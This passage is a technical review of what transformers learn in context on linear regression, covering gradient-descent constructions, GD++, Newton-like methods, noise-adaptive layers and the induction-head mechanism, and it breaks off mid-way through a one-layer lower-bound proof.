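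Least squares also gives 6 on this prompt, so the answer doesn't reveal which method a layer uses. The two methods give different answers for the context $(2,4)$, $(4,8)$. These points lie on the same line, so least squares still gives 6, but the gradient step gives a slope of $0.2\,(2\cdot4+4\cdot8)=8$ and an answer of 24. Doubling the inputs also doubles the labels, so each product $y_ix_i$ becomes four times as large while the step size stays fixed. Other methods make different errors, so we can use the errors to identify the algorithm. For example, ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large slopes to the squared error, gives 5 on the first prompt and about 5.7 on the second if the penalty is $w^2$.

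### What trained layers do

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single-head layer on prompts of 10 examples with 10-dimensional inputs. Each input coordinate was uniform between −1 and 1, the hidden rule was a random Gaussian vector, the labels had no noise, and every training step used new tasks. The control was a layer with the constructed weights. They set its only free parameter, the step size, by searching for the value with the lowest loss on 10,000 tasks.

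They compared the two layers' predictions and sensitivities (the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the query) on 10,000 validation tasks, with 5 random seeds. Both layers are linear in the query, so the sensitivity is the slope vector that the layer has inferred from the prompt. Comparing sensitivities therefore compares whole inferred models rather than single predictions. The alignment was almost perfect, and the losses were identical.

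The trained layer was also wrong in the same way as the gradient step. Ten noiseless examples determine a ten-dimensional linear rule exactly, but for inputs of this kind even the best-tuned gradient step leaves about half of the variance in the answers unexplained.

Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. The layer's output depends on the weights only through two matrix products, key with query and projection with value, and a constant factor can move from one product to the other without changing the output. After they corrected for this factor, the trained products visibly resembled the constructed ones. A third layer, with weights halfway between the trained and the constructed ones, had the same loss as both.

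They also tested the layers on a wider range of inputs than in training, and the losses of the trained layer and of gradient descent rose steeply along the same curve. This match adds almost no evidence that the two are alike, because every term in the output of a linear attention layer is a product of three token entries. If all inputs grow by a factor $\alpha$, the labels grow by $\alpha$ too, and the output grows by $\alpha^3$ whatever the weights are. Any two such layers with the same training loss and a well-tuned overall scale must therefore get worse along the same curve, even if their weights differ. Tests with normal, exponential and Laplace inputs are more informative, because they change the shape of the distribution as well as its width. In those tests, too, the trained layer behaved very much like gradient descent.

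Another test applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained for a single use. The layer and the gradient step both soon diverged when repeated. When each update was multiplied by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily for 50 steps.

The match depends on leaving out the softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues could not get a single softmax head to match the performance of a gradient step with any learning rate or starting weights they tried. Two heads did much better because they can cancel the softmax's unwanted constant offset. For small key-query products $z$, $e^z\approx 1+z$, so if one head computes roughly $1+z$ and another $1-z$, subtracting them leaves $2z$, which is linear attention. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports the same pattern in one-layer networks with several softmax heads. Training from random starting weights produces a positive and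 a negative group of heads, which together approximate a gradient step with a correction for the offset. Long prompts also reduce the difference between softmax and linear attention. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) relates the training of a softmax layer on this task to that of a linear layer with an infinitely long prompt.

### The best possible layer, and whether training finds it

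To see what else the layer could have learned, it helps to write down everything it can output. Leaving aside the final change of sign, any single head of linear attention with these tokens predicts

$$\hat y=\sum_i\big(u^\top x_i+v\,y_i\big)\big(x_i^\top A\,x_q+y_i\,c^\top x_q\big)$$

The vector $u$ and the number $v$ come from the value and projection matrices. The matrix $A$ and the vector $c$ come from the product of the key and query matrices. The layer takes a plain gradient step when $u$ and $c$ are zero and $A$ is a multiple of the identity. If $A$ is some other matrix, the layer performs preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the directions of the step.

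Three papers prove that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent is the best algorithm such a layer can implement. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) and *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) identify the weights that give the lowest loss. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that training can reach them. All three papers assume a single head and measure the loss as an average over infinitely many prompts.

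| Theorem | Inputs | Hidden rule | Label noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | $\mathcal N(0,I)$ | $\mathcal N(0,I)$ | Gaussian | Every layer with the lowest loss performs one plain gradient step |
| Ahn and colleagues | $\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$ | $\mathcal N(0,I)$ | None | One preconditioned gradient step attains the lowest loss |
| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett | $\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$ | $\mathcal N(0,I)$ | None | Training reaches that preconditioned step from a special starting point |

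Mahankali and colleagues first show that the loss equals a constant plus the squared distance between the slopes the layer computes and those of ridge regression, the best possible predictor for this task. The layer cannot carry out ridge regression, which requires inverting a matrix computed from the prompt, so the loss is lowest when the layer's slopes are as close to those of ridge regression as it can make them.

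One layer of linear attention learns a step of gradient descent because of two symmetries in the data. First, reversing the sign of the hidden rule and the noise reverses every label and the correct answer, and the reversed prompt is as likely as the original. Terms in the output that contain no label, or a label squared, don't change sign with the answer, so they only add error and the best layer omits them. The remaining terms have the form $\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top B\,x_q$ for some matrix $B$. Second, inputs and rules of this kind are equally likely in every direction, so the best step size is the same in every direction, and $B$ must be that step size times the identity.

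If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the second symmetry fails and so does plain gradient descent. Suppose that one coordinate has variance 4 and another has variance 1. With many examples, a plain step infers slopes close to $4\eta w_1$ and $\eta w_2$, and no single $\eta$ makes both correct. Ahn and colleagues find that the best matrix is

$$A=\Big(\frac{N+1}{N}\,\Sigma+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{N}\,I\Big)^{-1}$$

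up to scaling, where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances and the prompt average $\frac1N\sum_i y_ix_i$ takes the place of the sum. With unlimited examples, this multiplies the two slopes by 0.25 and 1, as it should. With ten examples the factors are about 0.20 and 0.63. The smaller factors make the predictions more cautious when a short prompt gives a noisy picture of the rule. The algorithm therefore depends on the distribution of the inputs and the length of the prompts, neither of which is a property of the architecture.

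Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that training finds this solution under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss is not convex, so convergence is not obvious. Their proof requires small starting weights, with $u$ and $c$ equal to zero and $A$ a random matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The terms that distinguish the layer from a gradient step therefore start at zero, and the symmetry under reversed signs keeps them there throughout training. Training then has to find the right matrix and scale. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett leave other random starting weights to future work. In experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, training from small random weights still reached the construction, so the special start is probably needed only for the proof.

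The formula also predicts how a trained layer fails. Training fixes the matrix $A$ at a value suited to prompts of the training length. For ten-dimensional Gaussian inputs with unit variance and training prompts of ten examples, $A$ is about 0.48 times the identity. Given a million noiseless examples at test time, the layer would still return only about 48% of the correct answer. Changing the spread of the inputs causes a similar error, for the same reason that the context $(2,4)$, $(4,8)$ produced an answer four times too large. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that the layer remains fragile even when the spread varies across training prompts. In their experiments, larger nonlinear transformers performed better.

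How training reaches the solution depends on details that hardly affect what the layer can express. Theorists usually merge the key and query matrices into one, whereas practical networks keep them separate. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows that in-context learning appears abruptly in the merged version, which has only two points at which training can come to rest. The separate version has exponentially many, and it learns in stages as its loss moves from one plateau to the next. The optimiser can also change how training proceeds. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), an idealised version of the Muon optimiser learns all the heads of a linear attention layer at the same time. As long as the key and query matrices are large enough, none of this changes which function has the lowest loss, but it may change what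 a network has learned if training stops early.

### How much else could the layer compute?

With ten-dimensional inputs, the general formula contains 121 numbers: ten in $u$, one in $v$, a hundred in $A$ and ten in $c$. One is redundant, because scaling one bracket up and the other down by the same factor changes nothing. A plain gradient step leaves only one of the remaining 120 free, the step size. The layer can therefore compute many other functions, and training selects a very small subset of those available.

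But the alternatives are mostly variants of a gradient step, so a forecast of "some kind of gradient step" was almost certain to be right. Of the 120 dimensions, 100 only change the matrix $A$, and every choice of $A$ gives a preconditioned gradient step if any matrix is allowed as a preconditioner. The other 20 add terms that are useless on symmetric data. A single layer cannot implement the serious rivals. Least squares and ridge regression need a matrix inverse, and two gradient steps multiply together more token entries than one layer can. Copying the nearest neighbour's answer requires comparing distances, which a cubic polynomial cannot do.

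This result is therefore weak evidence for the preference claim, which concerns algorithms that fit the training data *equally well*. Here, no two algorithms tie for the lowest loss. Mahankali and colleagues prove that every layer with the lowest loss computes the same function, and in one layer of linear attention that function determines the relevant weight products up to a constant factor. The layer cannot express least squares, and minimising the loss selects one algorithm from the small family it can express. The proof does not depend on whether the construction has few or small weights.

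Training does have several equally good solutions when the number of training prompts is small. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, simplify the layer by fixing its value matrix, which leaves $D(D+1)$ effective weights for inputs of dimension $D$, or 110 for $D=10$. The output is then linear in the weights, so they can solve the course of training exactly. With fewer prompts than effective weights and no weight decay, many settings of the weights generally fit all the training prompts perfectly, and training ends at the one nearest to the starting weights, as in other models that are linear in their weights. A gradient step does not fit the prompts perfectly, because it makes errors on prompts of limited length. So in the only case where several solutions are equally good, the layer memorises the prompts instead of learning the architectural default.

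The learned algorithm can also be described in other ways. A single gradient step from zero is the same calculation as averaging the products $y_ix_i$ and multiplying by a constant. Von Oswald and colleagues note that it can equally be described as kernel smoothing, which averages the labels with weights given by the similarity of each input to the query. They consider this description too limited because it does not extend to several layers, which can take repeated steps. That is a reasonable argument, but it relies on the behaviour of deeper networks, since a single layer fits all three descriptions.

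One layer is enough partly because each token in the prompt already contains both an input and its label, so the layer can multiply them directly. When von Oswald and colleagues presented inputs and labels as separate tokens, they needed a two-layer network with a softmax in the first layer, and it matched one gradient step rather than two. The first layer apparently combined each input with its label.

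### Hidden rules with something in common

The theorems above assume that the hidden rules average to zero. Real tasks usually have something in common. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) model this in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* by letting the rules vary around a fixed vector $\beta^*$.

A one-dimensional example shows why this matters. Suppose that slopes cluster around 10, the current slope is 11, and both context points are $(1,11)$. With a step size of 0.4, a gradient step from zero reaches a slope of 4.4. A step from 10 reaches 10.4, which is far better, because it has only the difference between 10 and 11 to make up. The ideal layer would therefore start from a learned vector $\beta$:

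$$w_1=\beta-\frac1N\,\Gamma\sum_i(\beta^\top x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

where the matrix $\Gamma$ takes the place of the step size.

Linear attention alone cannot do this. Every term in its output contains a context token, so it has no way to add the fixed amount $\beta^\top x_q$. It can only estimate the shared part from the examples, along with everything else, and the noise in that estimate grows with the size of $\beta^*$. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett compare it with a block that adds a linear MLP after the attention. For inputs with unit variance, they prove that the lowest loss of attention alone is higher by at least

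$$\frac{2}{3(N+1)}\,\|\beta^*\|^2$$

With 20 dimensions, 40 examples and every entry of $\beta^*$ equal to 10, this is about 32.5. The differences between the rules contribute a variance of only 20, so having no starting point adds more to the layer's error than predicting from $\beta^*$ alone and ignoring the examples would.

The MLP can fix the problem by taking the query directly from the residual stream and adding $\beta^\top x_q$ to the attention output. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that every such block with the lowest loss is effectively a gradient step from a learned starting point. This tests the influence of architecture better than the original match does, because adding a component changes the best algorithm in a predictable way. However, their convergence proof covers only training $\beta$ and $\Gamma$ directly, not training the block's own weights.

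They also trained a six-layer GPT-2 model with softmax attention on the same task, both with and without its MLPs. When the rules averaged to zero, the loss was 0.003 with MLPs and 0.024 without. When every entry of $\beta^*$ was 10, the loss was 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without. These results agree in direction with the theorem, although the theorem does not apply to this kind of network.

Adding attention heads does not make up for the lack of an MLP. *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for inputs of dimension $d$, heads beyond $d+1$ bring no improvement, and the layer still does not match the gradient step. Xie and colleagues trace this gap to the zero in the query token. In the general construction of von Oswald and colleagues, that entry holds the negative of the starting prediction, so zero is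 correct only if the starting slopes are zero. If the initial guess is the prediction of the average rule, a single head reproduces the gradient step again, but any other guess leaves a constant bias. Xie and colleagues therefore make the guess trainable, which adds one vector of weights to the layer.

### Nonlinear targets

Training a layer of linear attention on nonlinear rules often doesn't change the algorithm it learns. Mahankali and colleagues extend their theorem to targets $y=f(x)$, where $f$ is a random nonlinear function, such as a neural network of any depth with random Gaussian weights in its first and last layers. They assume $f$ is as likely as $-f$ and as any rotated version of itself. The best layer then still performs one step of gradient descent on a *linear* regression loss, though the step size may differ, so it fits a linear function to nonlinear data.

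Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, calculate how much of the pattern gets lost. Their targets have the form $y=f(w^\top x)$ plus noise, with a hidden direction $w$ and a fixed curve $f$. They split $f$ into a linear part and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it for Gaussian inputs. The size of the linear part is

$$a_1=\mathbb E[g\,f(g)],\qquad g\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

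In the limit of high dimension, the layer behaves exactly as if the target were linear with strength $a_1$ and the remainder were random noise. For $f=\sin$, the linear part accounts for about 85% of the target's variance, so the layer does fairly well. Its error can't fall below the other 15%, even with more training prompts or more varied tasks.

For $f=\cos$, the linear part is zero and the layer learns nothing. Letey and colleagues find that in such cases the error does not depend on the number of examples in the prompt or the number of training tasks. This is because, in the general formula, the layer's output changes sign whenever the query does, while $\cos(w^\top x_q)$ stays the same, so the two are uncorrelated whatever the weights are. With unlimited training prompts, the layer can do no better than answer zero every time.

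Fixing this failure requires changing the architecture. A better optimiser would not help, because the failure does not come from training preferring one solution over another. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) keeps the same attention layer but passes its output through a nonlinear function of one variable. A second stage of training fits this function after the attention weights are frozen. The prediction can then follow a curve, though it still depends on the examples only through the single number the attention layer produces.

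## What do deeper attention networks learn on the same task?

When von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention networks with several layers, the networks generally reached a lower loss than the same number of gradient descent steps with tuned step sizes. Since one layer learns one step, the simplest prediction would be that $K$ layers learn $K$ steps and reach the same loss as those steps. The construction does allow $K$ layers to implement $K$ steps, because each layer can take a step on what the earlier ones left unexplained.

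Deeper linear attention networks can compute terms of much higher degree than the forecast uses. Each term in a linear attention layer's output is a product of three token entries, so after $K$ layers a term can contain up to $3^K$ entries. Each further gradient step multiplies in only two more entries, so $K$ steps reach $2K+1$. Both limits are 3 at $K=1$, but at $K=5$ the network can reach 243 while gradient descent reaches 11.

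### GD++

The algorithm that did match is a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call *GD++*. The label entries take a gradient step as before, but each layer also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I-\gamma\,XX^\top)\,x_j,\qquad XX^\top=\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

Here $\gamma$ is a learned scalar. The construction needs no extra attention head. The value matrix keeps the input as well as the label, and the projection matrix multiplies the input part by $-\gamma$. In a one-layer network this would not affect the prediction, because the prediction comes from the label entry and no later layer uses the new inputs.

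GD++ helps a great deal when the network has more layers. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a step size small enough for the widest direction makes little progress in the narrow ones. The *condition number* $\kappa$ measures this imbalance as the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$, where each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared inputs along one direction. GD++ replaces every eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which shrinks large eigenvalues more than small ones if $\gamma$ is small enough. Suppose the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and each layer sets $\gamma = 1/(3\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue at that layer. Over five layers, the condition number falls from 9 to 4.3, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07 and 1.003. Once it is close to 1, a single gradient step nearly solves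 the problem.

Von Oswald and colleagues first tested a network that applies the same layer twice. Early in training the network resembled plain gradient descent, but by the end it aligned with GD++ instead, including on inputs outside the training range. Interpolating between the trained weights and the GD++ construction also worked. The value of $\gamma$ depended on the data, at about 0.18 for prompts of 10 examples and 0.03 for prompts of 100, whose eigenvalues are larger.

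They then trained five layers with separate weights. GD++ now needs a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all, and with these its predictions again agreed almost perfectly with the network's. But interpolating between the trained and the constructed weights raised the loss, even after the rescaling that had been enough for smaller networks. This doesn't prove that the five-layer network runs another algorithm, because two sets of weights can compute the same function even if the weights between them give a higher loss. It does mean that the evidence that this network runs GD++ comes only from its outputs.

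In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear attention networks to fill in the missing block of a matrix, a task that includes linear regression as a special case. They could prune each layer from eight heads to one with little effect on the error. The remaining weight products were almost diagonal and could be described with three numbers per layer. From these numbers, Lutz and colleagues derived an update rule that reproduced the network's internal values at each layer, with a mean squared difference below 0.0006. When the missing block is a single number, the rule is GD++. Networks with narrower attention, and networks whose heads each had access to only part of the data, learned the same rule.

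GD++ has more non-zero weights than plain gradient descent with the same number of layers, so predicting that training finds the algorithm with the fewest non-zero weights would have been wrong. GD++ also fits the data better and, as with one layer, the difference in loss is enough to explain which algorithm training finds.

### Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proposed a rival account. With $S=XX^\top$, the least-squares slopes are $S^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the hard part is the inverse. *Iterative Newton's method* starts from a rough guess $M_0$ for the inverse and improves it by

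$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad I-M_{k+1}S=(I-M_kS)^2$$

The error is squared at every iteration: 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. Gradient descent only multiplies its error by a fixed factor each time. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, the two methods need roughly

$$\text{gradient descent: } \kappa\log(1/\epsilon)\qquad\qquad \text{Newton: } \log\kappa+\log\log(1/\epsilon)$$

steps, up to constant factors. Newton's method is a *second-order* method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

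If Newton's method starts from $M_0=\alpha I$, $k$ iterations give exactly the same prediction as $2^k$ gradient steps of size $\alpha$, starting from zero, on a loss summed over the examples. With eigenvalues 9 and 1 and $\alpha=0.2$, each gradient step leaves 80% of the error. Six Newton iterations are equivalent to 64 such steps and leave less than a millionth of the error.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model with softmax attention on 20-dimensional regression, then froze it and trained a new readout for each layer to get that layer's prediction. They matched each layer to the number of Newton iterations, and the number of gradient descent steps, whose errors were most similar to the layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer added about three Newton iterations, and the last layers came close to least squares. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially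 with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

A harder version of the task gave half of the directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1. The directions changed with every prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for them. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, whereas gradient descent needed roughly 2,000 steps.

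Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers, at one iteration per layer. The trained network covered about three iterations per layer, so it was not following that construction. BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients, showed the same linear trend, and Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method, not necessarily Newton's.

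GD++ is one. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) prove in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that with suitable values of $\gamma$ it needs only about $\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\epsilon)$ layers, like Newton's method. The pattern already appears in the example with eigenvalues 9 and 1, where near the end the condition number's distance from 1 falls from 0.07 to 0.003, roughly the square of 0.07. Fu and colleagues cite the theorem as support for their own claim.

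The two accounts agree about speed but describe different mechanisms. Newton's method refines an estimate of the inverse and applies it to the labels at the end, while GD++ changes the tokens themselves and never forms an inverse. GD++ also takes less space, because it fits into the original tokens. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that linear attention can perform a Newton iteration in one or two layers, but its construction uses vectors about four times as long as the input to hold the matrices it works on.

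Giannou and colleagues trained linear attention networks with one to six layers and found that the networks' predictions lay between those of Newton's method and a third-order variant, which cubes the error at each iteration. They explain this by comparing the highest power of the matrix to be inverted that each method can reach. Two layers can reach the ninth power, two Newton iterations the seventh, and two third-order iterations the seventeenth. The forecast claim requires this kind of calculation, which ranks candidate algorithms using the architecture alone. However, they made the calculation after the experiment, and it sets only an upper limit, so it doesn't predict which algorithm below that limit a network will learn.

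### What matching outputs can show

A few Newton iterations can give the same answer as many gradient steps, so comparing final predictions can't distinguish the two. The argument against gradient descent is that a 12-layer network has too few layers to carry out 2,000 separate steps. This is a good argument against slow algorithms, but it doesn't show which fast algorithm the network uses.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on noiseless 8-dimensional regression. They compared ridge regression and least squares on prompts with fewer than eight examples, where many rules fit the examples and the two methods give different predictions.

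- One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was poor in absolute terms.
- Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression.
- Networks with eight or more layers matched least squares.

Adding noise to the labels had a similar effect. In experiments by Akyürek and colleagues, large transformers given noisy labels followed ridge regression with the best possible penalty, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the hidden slopes.

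The three depth ranges need not be three algorithms, because "ridge regression" and "least squares" each specify an answer that many procedures can reach. An iterative method that stops early gives answers much like those of ridge regression, because it has fitted the directions in which the inputs vary most and still underestimates the slopes in the others. Vladymyrov and colleagues saw this inside GD++, where early layers made predictions suited to noisy data and later layers made predictions suited to cleaner data. A single iterative algorithm that gets further in deeper networks could therefore produce much of the same pattern.

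Akyürek and colleagues also trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to recover particular quantities from a transformer's hidden vectors. The probes could recover the sum $\sum_i y_ix_i$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares slopes from around layer 12. We would expect this order from an algorithm that combines inputs and labels before solving for the slopes, but both gradient descent and the direct formula do that. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the quantity.

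Unusual prompts are a more demanding test. Doubling every label doubles the prediction of gradient descent, GD++, Newton's method, least squares and ridge regression with a fixed penalty, so unusually large labels should not change their relative accuracy if the inputs look normal. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer was brittle, while gradient descent was not, when the inputs had the same spread as in training but the labels came from a new distribution. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) used prompts altered to force a chosen wrong answer. The transformer and least squares disagreed more on these prompts as the chosen answer became more unusual, especially when the attack had been designed against the transformer.

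These results count against every standard candidate. They suggest that deep softmax transformers approximate least squares within the range of their training data, using some method that does not work outside it. Linear attention networks can also fail outside their training range, but the evidence that they learn a specific algorithm is stronger, because the networks of von Oswald and colleagues got worse in the same way as GD++. The networks of Giannou and colleagues stopped following a linear function when the query was far outside the training range. Their layers have no mask to exclude the query from the sums, so the output can contain high powers of the query, which probably explains the failure.

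### Prompts with different noise levels

If the amount of noise varies from prompt to prompt, so does the right ridge penalty, and a good algorithm has to estimate the noise. GD++ can't do this, because its prediction is always proportional to the labels. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear attention on prompts of 20 examples in 10 dimensions. In one version the labels had no noise, and in another the standard deviation of the noise was a different random number between 0 and 5 in each prompt. The table shows how much higher the loss was than that of ridge regression given the true noise level.

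| Layers | No noise: GD++ | No noise: all weights free | Mixed noise: GD++ | Mixed noise: all weights free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.768 | 1.768 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| 2 | 0.341 | 0.264 | 0.366 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.344 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.344 | 0.065 |
| 7 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.344 | 0.047 |

Without noise, GD++ performs nearly as well as anything the architecture learns, except at two and three layers. With mixed noise, GD++ stops improving after three layers, when it performs about as well as ridge regression with one compromise penalty for all prompts (0.365). The unrestricted seven-layer network slightly outperformed a tuned ridge method that first estimates the noise from the prompt (0.049).

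To find out how, Vladymyrov and colleagues studied networks with diagonal weights, in which four numbers describe everything a layer does:

$$x_j\leftarrow x_j+\omega_{xx}\sum_i(x_i^\top x_j)\,x_i+\omega_{xy}\,y_j\sum_i y_ix_i$$

$$y_j\leftarrow y_j+\omega_{yx}\sum_i(x_i^\top x_j)\,y_i+\omega_{yy}\,y_j\sum_i y_i^2$$

GD++ uses only $\omega_{xx}$ and $\omega_{yx}$. A negative $\omega_{yy}$ shrinks the prediction when the labels left over from earlier layers are large, a sign of noise. Ridge regression shrinks predictions in much the same way. With a large number $n$ of unit-variance examples, it multiplies the least-squares slopes by about $n/(n+\sigma^2)$, which for $n=100$ is 0.99 if $\sigma=1$ and 0.8 if $\sigma=5$. The $\omega_{xy}$ term, together with the following layer, shrinks the gradient step as noise increases. In a one-layer network neither term can affect the answer, because each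 either multiplies the query's own label entry, which starts at zero, or changes inputs that no later layer uses.

Networks with diagonal weights did about as well as unrestricted ones in most settings, and the unrestricted weights were mostly diagonal. When the noise level could take only two values, 1 and 3, the unrestricted seven-layer network had a lower loss (0.010 against 0.018), but the diagonal one did better at noise levels not seen in training.

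### Layer normalization, softmax and correlated prompts

Some components of real transformers that these models leave out could change which algorithm is easy. Least squares requires a division. With a single input variable and no intercept, the slope is $\sum x_iy_i/\sum x_i^2$. Linear attention can only multiply and add, so it has to approach the quotient step by step. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that gradient descent performs the division implicitly, by repeated multiplication and addition. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) adds that gradient descent is a natural fit for attention, which already computes products of its inputs. Layer normalization does divide, by a measure of each vector's size. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained linear attention networks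 of one and two layers with layer normalization did worse than gradient descent and GD++, while Giannou and colleagues found that it improved theirs.

Softmax matters most when the examples in a prompt resemble each other. Most earlier studies drew them independently, but neighbouring items in real sequences are usually related. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, work out the consequences for linear attention. If only the examples are correlated and the query is independent of them, a prompt of length $\ell$ is worth as much as an independent prompt of length

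$$\ell_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

where $\rho$ is the variance of the label noise. The number $k_2$ is the sum of an example's squared correlations with all examples, itself included, averaged over the prompt. It equals 1 for independent examples. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.7, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every further step, $k_2$ is about 2.9. Forty noiseless examples are then worth about 14. The formula assumes long prompts of high-dimensional inputs whose correlations die out well within the prompt.

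A query that is correlated with the examples just before it has the opposite effect, because those examples are especially informative about it. In experiments, linear attention gained modestly from this correlation, while softmax attention gained much more. Letey and colleagues call the difference an *architectural mismatch*. They suggest that softmax attention can put most of its weight on the examples that matter for a particular query, whereas linear attention only has access to sums over the whole prompt. They measured errors and did not identify the algorithm that softmax attention uses. Still, the two architectures evidently differ in a way that is not visible with independent examples but appears once the data have some order.

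### Is the gradient step still a building block?

In deep linear attention, GD++ updates the inputs in the same way as the labels. It subtracts from each token a multiple of a sum over the examples, weighted by their similarity to that token. The simple forecast was right about the operation but wrong that it applies only to the label entry.

A better forecast might use the symmetry of the data, as the one-layer proofs do. If no input direction is special, it is natural to look for weights that treat all directions alike, which leaves the four numbers per layer in the equations above. One could then find those numbers by minimising the loss, without examining a full-sized network. Vladymyrov and colleagues come close to this with their diagonal networks, although they believe that the diagonal and unrestricted networks are not identical. There is also no general proof that such weights are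 the best. Giannou and colleagues noted in 2024 that the best weights for several layers were still unknown, apart from a two-layer result by Ahn and colleagues that covers only certain sparse weights.

Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that if the query is left out of the sums, every layer of a linear attention network holds a linear model of the data, whatever the weights are. Finding such a model in each layer is therefore weak evidence about how the network updates it, including whether it uses a gradient step.

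The evidence that deep softmax transformers learn gradient descent is much weaker. A layer that makes as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps is not taking a single step, and the evidence from outputs, readouts and probes does not show that any layer's weights implement one.

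## Do induction heads follow from how attention is built?

The best-understood mechanism in softmax transformers trained on text is the induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in the input. Nobody predicted it, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) report in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that they discovered it while analyzing trained two-layer networks for an earlier project. Once they understood the mechanism, they worked out what an architecture needs to implement it, and they tested their analysis by building a network that meets this requirement in a different way.

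### Two heads in sequence

Suppose a network reads the tokens 7, 4, 9, 7 and must predict the next one. If the earlier pattern repeats, the answer is 4. Attention depends on how well a query matches a key, so for a head to attend from the last 7 to the 4, the key at the 4 must contain the information that a 7 came before it. The token 4 alone does not contain that information, so an earlier layer has to supply it.

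In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. In the second layer, the induction head takes its query from the current token and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote.

| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Matches the query 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | nothing | no |
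| 2 | 4 | 7 | yes |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | no |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | no |

The induction head attends to position 2 and copies the token there, which makes 4 a more likely prediction. The rule works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running networks on repeated sequences of random tokens.

The weights that implement an induction head can be very simple. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024) constructs one in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs. Each token vector has three blocks, which hold the token itself, the previous token and the output. Every query, key and value matrix is either zero or a multiple of the identity in a single block. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) gives a similar construction in which the first layer uses only relative position and the second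 uses only token content. The induction head is therefore a good candidate for an architectural default of two-layer transformers.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer transformer, each key depends only on its own token and position. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their ordinary one-layer models. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer cannot solve this task, however it is trained, unless it is very large.

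Their proof uses a game with two players. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$ and needs the $i$-th bit. Only Alice may send a message, and she does not know $i$, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. The players can turn this game into an induction task with the sequence

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2\, \dots\, e_k\, f_k\; ?$$

where the $f$'s are Alice's bits. Bob sets the marker $e_i$ in front of the bit he needs to "?" and all the other markers to 0. The last token is also "?", so the correct prediction is the bit that followed the earlier "?", which is the one Bob needs.

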